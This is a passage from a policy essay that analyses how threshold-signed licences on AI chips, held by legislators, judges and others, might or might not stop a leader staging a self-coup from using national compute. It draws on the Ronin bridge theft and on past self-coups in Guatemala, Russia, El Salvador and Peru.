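Nobody will know in advance how many keys the executive can capture (*c*) or silence (*d*), so the designers should consider what happens if they guess wrong. A scheme with eight keys and a threshold of three can withstand two captured keys and three silenced ones, but a third capture gives the executive control of the cluster. With a threshold of five, three captures leave him two keys short, but if three more keys are silenced, lawful users have only two left and can't use the cluster either. For protection against a self-coup, it seems better to err toward the higher threshold, because lawful users can recover from a stoppage more easily than a country can recover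 from a leader with a loyal AI workforce.

A stoppage may still suit the executive. Aarne and Petrie warn that a party that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could disable its rivals by refusing to sign for anyone else's. An executive with a separate supply of unlocked chips could disable those of universities, companies and provincial governments by detaining enough keyholders.

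Ansari leaves open what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Dropping silent holders from the count and requiring a majority of the rest would undo the main protection of a default-off scheme. Suppose the executive has captured two keys out of nine. If he silences six other holders, only three keys remain in the count and his two are a majority. With the threshold fixed at five, he could silence all seven other holders and still not get a licence.

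Detention silences a key temporarily, but keys can also be lost permanently. If five of the nine holders destroyed theirs, nobody could ever sign a licence again and the chips would be useless. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against this. In a self-coup, however, the police could find them, so backups reduce the number of silenced keys at the risk of more captured ones.

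### When the chips run until enough holders object

Under default-on, let *m* be the number of keyholders who must order the chips to stop. The survivors can do so only if

*n* − *c* − *d* ≥ *m*.

The executive therefore keeps the cluster once *c* + *d* exceeds *n* − *m*. Silencing a key now helps him as much as capturing one, and it is usually easier. He may only need to cut off a telephone or lock a door to silence a key, whereas to capture one he must persuade or threaten its holder, find the device it is on, or install a new holder.

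The formula overstates how well default-on schemes hold up because it assumes that a stop order reaches the chips. An executive who controls the data centre could block the order by unplugging the outside line, without capturing or silencing any keyholder. Petrie chose default-off because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. Under that design, unplugging the line would cut the chips off from the new licences they need to keep running.

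Under default-on, an executive who captures *m* keys can also order a stop himself, shutting down clusters that his opponents or a defiant province are using. Preventing this requires *c* < *m*. Combining that with the survivors' condition gives a minimum of 2*c* + *d* + 1 keys, the same as under default-off. However, if the executive silences more holders than planned for, the clusters stop under default-off but keep working for him under default-on.

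With a lower *m*, fewer of the remaining holders are needed to stop the chips. If one is enough, the executive has to capture or silence all nine, but any one captured or quarrelsome holder could also shut down a hospital's computing. There is little research to guide this choice. Ansari notes that schemes requiring several jurisdictions to agree before chips are disabled exist only as concepts, without a detailed design.

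Aarne and Petrie use one threshold for changing the rules that the chips enforce and another for extending them. In their basic arrangement, all the approving states must sign any change. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and the chips lock if nobody renews it. A majority can extend the existing rules, so that one state cannot block renewal. If nine domestic keyholders used this arrangement, an executive with five captured keys could keep the old rules in force indefinitely, but he could not loosen them while one holder refused. This would help only if the old rules already forbade what he wanted to do. A rule about the size of training runs, for example, would not stop him from using existing models to draw up arrest lists.

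### Nine keys after a self-coup

Suppose three legislators, two judges, two provincial governors, one foreign body and one citizen panel each hold a key, and five of the nine must sign. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a default-on scheme with the same holders, in which five must sign to stop the chips.

| What the executive does | Captured | Silenced | Surviving | Default-off | Default-on |
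|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detains the three legislators | 0 | 3 | 6 | Survivors can license lawful use | Survivors can stop the chips |
| Detains the legislators and both judges | 0 | 5 | 4 | Neither side can run the cluster | Executive runs the cluster |
| Detains the legislators and replaces the judges with loyalists | 2 | 3 | 4 | Neither side can run the cluster | Executive runs the cluster |
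| Replaces both the legislators and the judges with loyalists | 5 | 0 | 4 | Executive runs the cluster | Executive runs the cluster |

If the executive detains only the legislators, the scheme works as intended, because six keyholders can still act and only five are needed. If he also replaces the judges, he controls two keys and the remaining holders have four. Neither side has five, so the cluster stops for everybody. With a threshold of four, the remaining holders could keep it running, and the executive would still be two keys short.

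The last row differs from the one above it only in the succession rule. If the executive may fill the legislators' places, their three silenced keys become captured keys, which gives him five. Raising the threshold to six would block him, but the four survivors could not reach it. Once the captured keys outnumber the surviving ones, no threshold can both block the executive and let the survivors act.

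That result would be the same whether the three legislators were in custody or at home, and however brave they were, because they would no longer count as keyholders under the scheme.

### One decree can remove a whole class

Keyholders of the same kind tend to be captured or silenced together because they are subject to the same statute, payroll and police force. A decree that closes a legislature applies to every member, and Fujimori and Saied each dismissed dozens of judges. The calculation so far assumes instead that the executive has to win keys one at a time.

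An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the nine keys has a 20 per cent chance of capture, independently of the rest. The executive then has about a 2 per cent chance of capturing five or more. If he instead captures whole classes, again with a 20 per cent chance for each, he gets either all three legislators or none, and his chance of reaching five keys rises to about 9 per cent.

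Adding keys can weaken the scheme. If six more legislators each receive a key and the threshold rises to eight out of fifteen, legislators hold nine keys, so a single successful move against the legislature is enough to defeat the scheme. The executive's chance of success returns to 20 per cent, the same as if one class held all the keys.

Removing keys can make the scheme harder to capture. If each of the five classes has one key and the threshold is three, the executive must capture three classes, and his chance of doing so falls to about 6 per cent. This smaller scheme would also survive every attack in the table. If he silences the legislators' key and captures the judges', the other three keys can still license lawful use. If he captures the legislators' key instead of silencing it, he has two keys, which is still below the threshold.

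A single legislator holding the legislature's key would be easy to bribe or threaten. The legislature could split its key again, so that two of three legislators must cooperate to cast its one vote. Alternatively, a valid licence could require signatures from several named groups instead of a total number of signatures. Either method lets a class have many holders without giving it more weight. A large panel of citizens could share one vote in the same way.

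The classes are not fully independent of one another either. The Korean martial law decree covered both the National Assembly and local councils. In the nine-key scheme, a decree against both legislators and governors would reach five keys. An executive backed by the army could probably detain holders from every domestic class within a few days. For design purposes, two keyholders are independent if the executive would need a separate order, carried out by different people, to reach each one. By that test, a provincial governor with her own police adds more protection than a fourth legislator.

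### The Ronin theft

No government has attacked a multi-key compute scheme, but thieves have attacked similar schemes that guard money. One of the largest thefts, from the Ronin blockchain, shows how far the number of keys can exceed the number of independent keyholders. Ronin supports the online game Axie Infinity, and the company Sky Mavis develops both. Players moved currency in and out of Ronin through a "bridge". Fortune (2022) reported that each deposit or withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approved transactions.

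On 23 March 2022, attackers obtained five validators' signatures and withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The stolen funds were worth $615 million, according to *Now we know who's behind one of the largest crypto heists* (Daniel, 2022).

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's account of the attack, says that the attackers compromised one employee and used that person's access to get into Sky Mavis's systems, which gave them all four keys. They got the fifth signature they needed through the Axie DAO, a separate organisation linked to the game, which ran another validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had asked the DAO for help with heavy traffic, and the DAO had allowed it to sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the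 attackers could use it from inside Sky Mavis's systems.

The bridge had nine keys but at most six independent holders, because Sky Mavis held four. The forgotten permission reduced that number to at most five, so one break-in was enough to capture five keys. With only four keys left, no threshold could have blocked the thieves while still letting the remaining holders operate the bridge.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five of nine validators because some fell behind or got stuck. Sky Mavis had accepted a greater risk of theft so that withdrawals would continue when a few validators were silent. After the attack, it raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped a thief with five keys but meant that two silent validators could freeze the bridge.

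The company called the small number of validators the root cause and set a long-term goal of more than 100. That seems at best half right, because a hundred validators would be safer only if different parties ran them. If one company ran 51 of them under a simple majority rule, one break-in would again be enough. Separating the holders was the more useful repair, and the old permission shows that they have to stay separate. A compute scheme could lose its independence the same way if legislators and judges let one government IT office look after their keys, or if a temporary proxy from a busy week stayed in force.

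The attackers also went unnoticed for six days. Ronin's software accepted the withdrawals because the signatures were valid, and Sky Mavis, which had no system for tracking large withdrawals, found out only when a user could not take money out. Keyholders who thought they were blocking an executive might also find out late that he had been running the cluster with keys they believed were safe.

Daniel reports that the US Treasury linked the Ronin theft to Lazarus, a hacking group backed by the North Korean state. Those hackers had to work in secret from abroad and trick an employee, but a head of government can send police to a keyholder's house or replace the keyholder by decree. The theft therefore provides little evidence of how keyholders behave under threat, and a domestic executive could probably collect keys that share an owner or an office faster than the hackers did.

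### Keys that belong to an office and keys that belong to a person

A succession rule can attach a key to an office or to a named person. A key attached to the office of chief justice passes to whoever next becomes chief justice. Keys then change hands after elections and retirements, and no private citizen keeps a public power for life. But anyone who controls appointments to these offices also controls who holds the keys. An executive who can dismiss the chief justice and appoint a friend can capture that key without threatening her.

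If a key belongs to an official personally, the executive does not gain it by dismissing her. He has to find her and make her sign, and until he does, her key is at worst silenced. Attacks therefore tend to silence personal keys but capture keys attached to offices. A scheme needs two extra keys to withstand each capture and only one to withstand each silenced key, so making keys personal reduces the number of extra keys it needs.

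In the nine-key example, if the two dismissed judges keep their keys and stay free, six holders can still act after the executive detains the legislators, so lawful use continues. If he jails the judges too, nobody can run the cluster, even though he has captured no keys.

Personal keys also have drawbacks. Holders die, move abroad or lose interest, and each time this happens another key is silenced. A legislator who has been voted out would still have a say over the country's computing, which is hard to defend in a democracy. Personal keys also give the executive more reason to use violence against holders, because an administrative order is no longer enough to get the key.

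A mixed rule looks better than tying keys only to the person or only to the office. A key could belong to a person for a fixed term and then pass to the next holder of the office, but only on the scheduled date and only if holders from other classes sign the transfer. An official dismissed before that date would keep the key. Freezing keys until a new legislature sits would not be enough. In Peru, Fujimori's allies controlled the new congress and would have received the keys through an apparently regular process. A chip cannot judge whether a new legislature is lawful, so the holders who sign the transfer would have to.

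The technology limits what a succession rule can do. If the holders have shares of a single signing key, they can issue new shares to new people without changing the chips, but in standard schemes this takes at least *k* of the existing shares. Suppose the threshold in the nine-key scheme were four, and the executive had detained the legislators and replaced the judges. The four remaining holders could reissue the shares among themselves and exclude the loyalist judges. But the old shares would still work together unless their holders had erased them. The legislators and judges would hold five of them, so an executive who later forced the legislators to give theirs up could sign.

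If each holder has a separate key, each chip needs a list of the public keys it accepts, and replacing a holder means changing that list. Petrie would build the public keys into the circuit, so a dismissed holder's key would remain valid for the life of the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that accept updates if enough of the designated parties authorise them, and an update could change the rules for accepting later ones.

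If keyholders can be replaced, the scheme has a second threshold, the number of signatures needed to replace one. Suppose five holders must sign to run the cluster but only three to appoint a new holder. An executive who captures three keys can then appoint loyalists until he has five, so the scheme's real threshold is three. Replacing a holder should therefore take at least as many signatures as running the cluster, preferably from several classes of keyholder. But if the number is too high, vacancies may go unfilled. If seven of nine holders must approve a replacement and one dies, the absence of two others is enough to block the appointment. Over the years, a scheme could lose as many keys to vacancies as to a self-coup.

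## How quickly would a refusal take effect, and what else would it stop?

An executive who stages a self-coup can keep using the cluster until the licences his chips have already accepted run out, because nobody can recall those licences. Signing thresholds only affect whether he can get new ones.

### From random number to halt

Petrie's off-switch design uses small circuits on the chip called security blocks. Each licence tops up a block's usage allowance, a counter that stops the block when it reaches zero. A 128-bit random number ties each licence to one block, and a chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of data to request licences for all its blocks.

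Each block can do something as simple as sending data left or right according to the first digit of an address. A chip with thousands of these blocks disabled produces useless output, so an attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. The circuit that checks signatures takes up nearly the whole block, at about 9,000 logic gates, and the random number generator needs only about 70 transistors.

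Petrie calculates the chance that a new number matches one the authorisers have already approved, which would let the owner reuse an old licence. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, and gets about 1 in 10²⁵. (His assumptions multiply to 3.65 trillion licences, not the 36 trillion he prints, so the true chance is ten times smaller.)

This is a design on paper. Ansari rates off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks some chip functions when a customer buys a licence. But Intel did not build it to resist a government.

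Two papers from 2026 develop related ideas but don't build the blocks. *Resourced Authority* adds a voting system to signed licences and analyses it mathematically, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* simulates chips that slow down instead of stopping. The closest thing to a physical test involved the sealed chips with a second processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed. A forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but says the technology is not ready for use and no projects are active.

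### How long the executive keeps running

Suppose a licence allows full use of the compute for a fixed period, the owner renews it only when it runs out, and the self-coup is equally likely to start at any point in that period. A refusal to renew would then leave the executive with full use of the compute for half the period on average, and for the whole period at most.

Petrie's paper mentions several licence lengths. The calculation above uses two licences a day, and other passages use one. He suggests licences valid for "days" so that chips can keep running through network failures, counted as three days in the table. He also considers monthly licences for a special type of block that uses no cryptography. The table's last two columns give the chance that the chips stop within six hours, the length of Yoon's martial law, and within 16 days, the time Peru's ousted legislators took to swear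 in a rival president.

| Licence length | Average delay | Longest delay | Stopped within 6 hours | Stopped within 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 25% | 100% |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 3 days | 8% | 100% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | under 1% | 53% |

These averages are too favourable to the keyholders, because a leader can time his self-coup to start just after the cluster renews and get the full period. If different chips renewed at different times, a refusal would shut them down a few at a time, and he would get only half as much computing as from a freshly renewed cluster, whenever he started. A large training run, which needs all its chips together, would probably fail early.

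Careful operators would also renew before the allowance ran out. If each chip held a three-day reserve and received a top-up twice a day, keyholders would sign often, but a refusal would still take at least two and a half days to stop anything. Both of Petrie's figures could therefore be correct. The size of the reserve, not the frequency of signing, would then determine how long the executive could keep using the chips after a refusal.

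He could also build up a bigger reserve in advance. Petrie's rules for the counter set no maximum, so an owner could collect several licences per chip in the weeks before a self-coup. To prevent this, keyholders would have to track the allowance they had approved for each chip, or the chip would need a cap.

The allowance also limits operations rather than hours. An executive who ran the chips at a tenth of their speed could stretch three days' allowance over a month. He would have to keep them powered, because the counter returns to zero when a chip loses power. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including elapsed time and time switched on. The licence in *Resourced Authority* has both a computing budget and an end date. The end date would stop him from stretching the budget further, but the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot set back.

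On Petrie's assumptions, the authorisers would have to approve two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. No judge can do that by hand, so her key would probably sit in a machine that signs automatically. That machine would keep signing after the police arrested her unless someone stopped it. Her arrest would act as a refusal only if the machine required her to confirm regularly. If she confirmed once a day and licences lasted 12 hours, the refusal could take up to 36 hours to take effect. The police could also force her to confirm.

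### Which part of a self-coup the keys could affect

Even with 12-hour licences, refusing to renew them would have had little effect on the night of 3 December 2024. The Korean assembly voted to lift martial law two and a half hours after Yoon declared it on television, and the chance that a licence would have run out by then is about one in five. If Yoon had renewed just before the broadcast, his chips would have run until half past ten the next morning, six hours after martial law ended.

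In Peru and Tunisia, a refusal would have had much more time to take effect. A three-day licence signed on the day Fujimori closed congress would have expired well before he dismissed more than a hundred judges and prosecutors later that month. In Tunisia, even a monthly licence would have run out before Saied set aside most of the constitution. If AI systems had been doing the work of officials in either country, a refusal could have left the president short of staff while he was still taking over the courts and ministries.

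Keys could therefore matter most in the days and months when the executive is consolidating power, until it captures enough of them or finds chips without locks. They would do much less against the first wave of arrests. Drawing up a list of 14 people takes very little computing, and a leader could do this the week before, when the keyholders had no reason to refuse. A known three-day limit might deter some leaders but lead others to prepare more thoroughly.

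### Hospitals, banks and defence

A security block cannot detect what its chip is computing. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work, so in his design a refusal aimed at the interior ministry would stop every user of the cluster. A hospital using the cluster to read scans and a bank using it to screen payments for fraud would lose service at the same time as the police. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises full shutdown for disabling harmless work and creating a single point of failure.

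An executive could move hospitals onto the clusters his police used, then blame the keyholders for every operation cancelled because of a refusal. Surviving keyholders with enough signatures could license the hospitals' chips, but anyone who controlled the building could then use them. So a signature threshold that lets lawful users keep their computing does not by itself prevent others from using it.

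Defence is the hardest case. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military comes to depend largely on AI, whoever controls those systems will in effect control the country. Exempting military clusters would leave the executive with the computing that matters most. If they were locked, a constitutional dispute could weaken the country's defences while a foreign enemy was watching. Military operators would also dislike sending random numbers out of data centres they keep disconnected from outside networks, and Petrie acknowledges that this could raise fears of leaks. *Resourced Authority* excludes military systems from its voting scheme because mistakes there may be irreversible.

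### Mistaken alarms and real emergencies

Keyholders may also refuse because of a false report, or because they misread a lawful emergency decree. A reserve of allowance protects users from such mistakes. If each chip has at least two and a half days of allowance left, holders who refuse on Monday night can find out the truth and sign on Tuesday before anyone loses service. With 12-hour licences and no reserve, some chips would stop within minutes. But a reserve that keeps a hospital running also gives the executive the same extra time to use its chips.

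Shorter licences also make an accidental stoppage more likely. Suppose the chips have no reserve and one renewal in a thousand fails because too few holders' machines respond in time. With 12-hour licences there are 730 renewals a year, and the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is about 52 per cent. With three-day licences it is about 11 per cent. Faulty hardware can also cause stoppages. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts from tamper sensors could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips even if they are rare on any single chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a fault that affects each chip once in 100,000 days would occur about once a day.

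*Resourced Authority* recommends that a halt be a pause followed by a review with due process, not an instant kill switch. This seems wise in ordinary disputes, but after a self-coup the executive may have closed the body that would conduct the review. If a refusal lapsed unless the key holders confirmed it by a deadline, the executive could end it by detaining them until then. A safer rule would keep the refusal in force until enough key holders signed again.

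The design in the same paper requires more support to start an AI system than to keep it running, so that the system doesn't switch on and off when opinion is evenly balanced. Applied to compute keys, this rule would help an executive who already had the cluster running. If starting it took six signatures and continuing took only four, he could run it indefinitely with four captured keys.

In a real emergency, such as a war or an earthquake, holders may be willing to sign but unreachable. Petrie suggests using satellite links, or couriers to carry the random numbers and licences on storage devices. A power failure would be worse than a broken network because it would wipe the allowance on every affected chip. When power returned, a hospital cluster would have no permission to run, even if its last licence was meant to last much longer.

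Keyholders also could not store signed licences in a safe for such a day, because a block that restarts will need a licence for a new random number, which they cannot predict. An alternative block in Petrie's paper has no random number generator. It combines a permanent identity number with a count of the licences it has used, so the holders would know the next numbers and could sign ahead. But an executive planning a self-coup would know where the safe was, and could send the police to seize it and then use the licences.

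Letting the head of government override the keyholders in an emergency would be simpler, but it would defeat the purpose of having them, because he would declare an emergency on the day of the self-coup, as Yoon did.

### Protecting essential services

Petrie suggests different signing keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals one set. A country could use the same method to give hospitals their own chips, with separate keyholders and a lower threshold. But once the executive's forces controlled the building, he could use those chips for his own purposes. Keeping the hospital batch small would limit what he could do with it, but would leave hospitals with little spare capacity in a disaster.

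More elaborate chips could restrict what runs without a licence. Petrie and colleagues propose always allowing a baseline of computing, which they liken to a bill of rights because it limits the power of whoever issues licences. Chips in small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything. Larger clusters could run only programs that authorities had signed as safe, such as one AI model with fixed safeguards.

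The small-cluster rule would stop the executive from joining the chips together to train a powerful new model. It would do much less to stop him from using an existing one, because copies of a model need little communication with each other. If a hundred small clusters each ran a few copies, together they might handle the paperwork for a purge.

Approving specific programs looks more promising if the programs are narrow. A general assistant that writes discharge letters could also draft arrest warrants, but a model that only reads X-rays is of no use to a police chief. Petrie and colleagues concede that the chips cannot detect who really benefits from a computation. They also warn that irrevocable approval is risky, since people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. But if approval could be revoked, a captured majority of keyholders might cut off hospitals in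 a defiant province.

### Slowing the chips down

Chips could also slow down when a licence expires. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which performance would fall to 1 per cent of normal. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, which might keep a few vital services running if their operators could agree on whose work came first. The executive would have access to the same remaining capacity, and if his forces held the data centre, they could put his work first.

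*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* tests ways to slow AI more than other work by restricting different parts of the memory system in a simulated Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. A language model first reads the user's text and then writes a reply. Cutting one of the chip's shared memory stores to an eighth of its size slowed reading by about 80 per cent but had almost no effect on writing. Making the same store respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed writing instead. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics tasks, generally lost much less speed, although restricting a different memory slowed one of them considerably.

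This would protect a weather forecast or an engineering simulation better than a shutdown would. It could not restrict an interior ministry's language model and spare a hospital's, because both depend on the same parts of the chip. An 80 per cent cut would leave the executive with the equivalent of 20,000 chips from a cluster of 100,000. He could reserve that capacity for the police or switch to a smaller, faster model. The researchers regard that switch as a success because they aim to make a dangerous AI less capable, but a smaller model may still be good enough to sort informers' reports.

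The paper considers triggering the slowdown with a signed command. Like any default-on scheme, this has the weakness that the chip keeps running at full speed if the command never reaches it. To be useful against a self-coup, the chip would instead have to slow down by default whenever its licence ran out.

### New keys after lawful government returns

When a self-coup fails, the returning keyholders have to decide whether their old keys are still safe. Police who extracted a private key could have copied it before handing it back. Petrie recommends storing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without releasing the key. If a holder recovers an undamaged module, the key is much less likely to have been copied, although the executive may have signed messages with the module while he had it.

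Replacing a doubtful key is difficult in Petrie's design because the public keys are part of the chip's wiring. He chose this over one-time programmable memory to reduce the risk that someone sets the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. A country could retire the chips, but replacements take years to design and manufacture, and hospitals would need computing in the meantime.

Recovery would be faster if chips accepted updated lists of keys, unless the executive had already used captured keys to remove the lawful holders from the list. A second set of keys, held by people outside his reach, could protect against this. These keys could replace other keys but not license computing, so he would have to capture them too. If the holders were foreign, however, they could decide which government to recognise as lawful.

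How much of this is necessary depends on how long the self-coup lasts. After the six-hour self-coup in Seoul, officials might have had to check only a few keys. Fujimori stayed in power for more than eight years after closing congress, which is longer than the five-year service life that Petrie assumes for chips. After a self-coup that long, a restored government would probably inherit chips that the executive had bought himself.

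Unused permissions are easier to deal with. Once a lawful government controls the building, it can switch every chip off and on. This sets the allowances to zero and makes blocks that use random numbers reject any licences the executive had stored. Blocks that use a predictable count would still accept his stored licences, so the new holders would have to find and destroy every copy.

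## Could legislators and judges still use their keys?

Legislators and judges have the best constitutional claim to refuse a president who breaks the law, but they are also the people he moves against. Gretchen Helmke explains why in *Institutions on the Edge* (2017), using a theory of failed bargaining that she tests on 18 Latin American countries. A president with strong constitutional powers but few allies in the legislature has to guess how much he must concede to stay in office. If he expects bargaining to fail, he may close the legislature or fill the courts with supporters before his opponents can remove him. Fujimori defended closing Peru's congress by saying that its members would otherwise have deposed him.

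Helmke's *Could Trump set off a constitutional crisis?* (Good Authority, 2017) draws on data from 1985 to 2008. When the opposition controls the legislature, about one president in 20 faces an attempt to oust him, compared with one in five among presidents with strong constitutional powers. Few presidents respond by closing the legislature. As their powers rise from moderate to high, the risk of closure roughly doubles, and the threat to the courts more than quadruples, whichever party controls the legislature.

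Under a key scheme, the legislators most willing to refuse are therefore the most likely to lose their seats or be detained. If the president's party has the majority, its legislators are safe but have little reason to refuse. Judges are at risk whichever party has the majority. Keys could make matters worse, because a president has one more reason to move first against a hostile legislature if it can stop the government's computing.

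Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that Helmke never considers the army, which can make an impeachment or a court ruling worthless by siding with the president. Her theory is therefore a better guide to when a president will be tempted to stage a self-coup than to whether it will succeed.

### Guatemala, 1993

President Jorge Serrano's party held a minority of seats in Guatemala's 116-seat Congress, and in spring 1993 he lost the allies whose votes he relied on. According to Hernández-Pico's *Guatemala*, security forces blocked the gates of Congress and surrounded the Supreme Court at about six in the morning on 25 May. Police tried to seize the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, at home, but he escaped over the rooftops. At 7:15 Serrano announced on radio and television that he was suspending 46 articles of the constitution and dismissing Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional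 Court. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori* that he put the presidents of Congress and the Supreme Court under house arrest.

The Constitutional Court met that morning anyway, and by the afternoon it had declared Serrano's decree void. The judges acted on their own initiative, without anyone bringing a case, as Larios Hernández explains in *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*. They ordered the government to publish the ruling in the official gazette, but the government neither published nor obeyed it. Police occupied the court's building, so the judges met in secret. On 31 May they ordered the interior and defence ministers to help enforce the ruling. The next day the army invited the judges to the presidential palace, where the defence minister told them that the army would comply and that Serrano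 was leaving office. This account comes from García Laguardia, one of the judges.

The electoral tribunal also resisted. Serrano had left it in place because he wanted it to call elections for an assembly that would rewrite the constitution. On 26 May its 81-year-old president, Arturo Herbruger Asturias, told him that the tribunal would not call any elections until the constitution was back in force.

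Members of Congress also met in secret. On 27 May, 73 of them called on the army to overthrow Serrano, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guatemalans Protest Leader's Power Grab*. After Serrano left, his vice president, Gustavo Espina, tried to take over with the army's support. Members' most effective act was to stay away, as most of them refused to form the quorum Espina needed to take office. On 4 June the Constitutional Court ruled that Espina had taken part in the self-coup and could not serve, and it gave Congress 24 hours to choose someone else. Congress voted 61 to 54 for de León Carpio over Herbruger, with one abstention. Herbruger then withdrew, and de León Carpio won the second ballot almost unanimously.

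The court would probably have failed without the army, and the army had other reasons to abandon Serrano. The United States and Germany had suspended aid, exporters feared losing access to the American market, and protesters were defying a ban on demonstrations. Hernández-Pico suspects that hardline officers had pushed Serrano into the self-coup and dropped him when it went badly. A 1993 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *The Coup Was Military, After All*, also blames the high command. If they are right, the ruling mainly gave the officers a respectable reason to abandon him.

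The electoral tribunal and the absent members of Congress each withheld something that Serrano or Espina needed. The court instead gave orders to other people, and it had to wait a week until they agreed. A compute key would let its holder withhold something the president needed, as the tribunal did. He could not simply ignore her, but he could try to replace her. Two days after Serrano dismissed the Supreme Court's judges, he was swearing in nine new ones of his own choice.

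### Russia, 1993

Boris Yeltsin also faced a hostile parliament, but he had more public support. Riddle's *Russia's Lost Guardian* recounts that a majority of voters backed him and his policies in a referendum in April 1993. On 21 September he issued a decree dissolving parliament. He admitted that the constitution gave him no authority to do so, but said it offered no acceptable way out of the crisis. Hours later the Constitutional Court ruled 9 to 4 that the decree was unconstitutional and grounds for impeachment, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

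Parliament voted to strip Yeltsin of his powers and named his vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, as acting president. Members stayed in their building, the White House, while supporters put up barricades outside. The Moscow Times' *Crisis Chronology* describes an armed uprising by parliament's side on Sunday 3 October. Yeltsin then ordered tanks and airborne troops to shell and storm the White House, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The official death toll was 147, but the true number is still unknown, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013).

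Both institutions had quickly rejected the decree by formal vote, and they lost because the army obeyed Yeltsin. If they had held compute keys and Russia's government had depended on AI, a three-day licence signed on the day of the decree would have expired ten days before the assault. Its expiry might have disrupted the ministries, but the army could still have used its tanks without a licence.

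Keys would also have made the institutions in the White House harder for outsiders to judge. By October each side was accusing the other of a coup, and one of the keyholders had armed supporters in the streets. A keyholder elsewhere deciding whether to sign could have found respectable people on both sides.

### When the president has a majority

Fifteen months after El Salvador's President Bukele backed down from his threat to dissolve the assembly, his party held a large majority in it, so he no longer needed the threat. On 1 May 2021, the day the new members took their seats, the assembly voted by 64 of 84 to remove the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that decides constitutional cases. The judges declared their removal unconstitutional that night, but police escorted their replacements into the building.

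The new judges soon reinterpreted the constitution's ban on consecutive presidential terms, and Bukele won a second term in 2024. In July 2025 the assembly abolished term limits. CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) cites these events as an example of how a leader can capture institutions through their own procedures.

Suppose El Salvador had used the five-class scheme, with one key per class and a threshold of three. The election would have given Bukele the legislators' key, and the vote on 1 May would have given him the judges'. The assembly also replaced the attorney general that night, so if an independent prosecutor had held one of the other keys, Bukele would have had the three he needed. A judge whom legislators can dismiss is not independent of them, even in a separate branch of government.

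Several leaders have since used parliaments to extend their rule. In October 2025, Djibouti's parliament voted unanimously to remove the age limit that would have stopped President Ismaïl Omar Guelleh from running again, and in April 2026 he won a sixth term with an official 97.8 per cent of the vote. Chad's parliament abolished presidential term limits, also in October 2025. In July 2026, Zimbabwe's President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed an amendment that lengthens his term from five years to seven, moves the next general election from 2028 to 2030, and lets parliament choose future presidents.

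These leaders did not stage self-coups in the narrow sense, because they did not coerce or close the legislature, though CIVICUS reports that people who protested were abducted, beaten and jailed. The leaders would still have captured the legislature's key, without a military takeover to alert the other keyholders. Outsiders might not warn them either. Pousadela (2026) points out in *The Legal Path to Autocracy* that a military takeover can get a country suspended from the African Union, whereas presidents who rewrite the rules have so far faced no penalty.

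Zimbabwe also shows a weakness in the succession rule. The amendment extended the sitting parliament's term along with the president's, so the members who voted for it gained two more years in office. If their keys passed to new holders after the next general election, they would also keep the keys for two more years. Transferring the keys on a fixed calendar date would be safer, provided that key holders outside parliament must approve any change to the date.

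Legislators who tolerate gradual change may still refuse a sudden self-coup. In South Korea, 18 members of Yoon's own party voted to lift martial law. Peru's congress tried to remove President Castillo in March 2022 but got only 55 of the 87 votes it needed. It scheduled another attempt for 7 December, and that morning Castillo announced that he was dissolving congress, a pre-emptive strike of the kind Helmke describes. About two hours later, 101 of the 130 members voted to remove him. New corruption allegations may explain some of the increase, and members could also see that no troops had come. Still, the announcement seems to have led many members to vote against him, and he might have survived without it.

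A president's majority is a poor predictor of how legislators would use a key on the first night of a self-coup. It better predicts what they would do over the following months, when the president has had time to reward or threaten them individually.

Legislators can themselves be the danger. *A ascensão do autoritarismo legislativo* (2025), an article in the Portuguese-language edition of the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that in Guatemala, and above all in Peru, strong authoritarian tendencies have recently come from within parliament. A legislative majority with a veto over frontier compute could deny computing to a lawful president's government until he gave in. This is a good reason to count the legislature as only one of several classes of keyholder, so that it can't stop the clusters alone.

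### Can a court rule fast enough?

Courts have often ruled within a day of a president's attack on the constitution, but how quickly they ruled has had little to do with whether the ruling worked.

| Court | Time taken to rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, May 1993 | Same day | Serrano left after a week, once the army agreed |
| Russia, September 1993 | Within hours | Yeltsin ignored the ruling and suspended the court |
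| El Salvador, February 2020 | A few days | Bukele withdrew his threat |
| El Salvador, May 2021 | Same night | Police installed new judges |
| South Korea, April 2025 | 111 days after impeachment | Yoon lost office |

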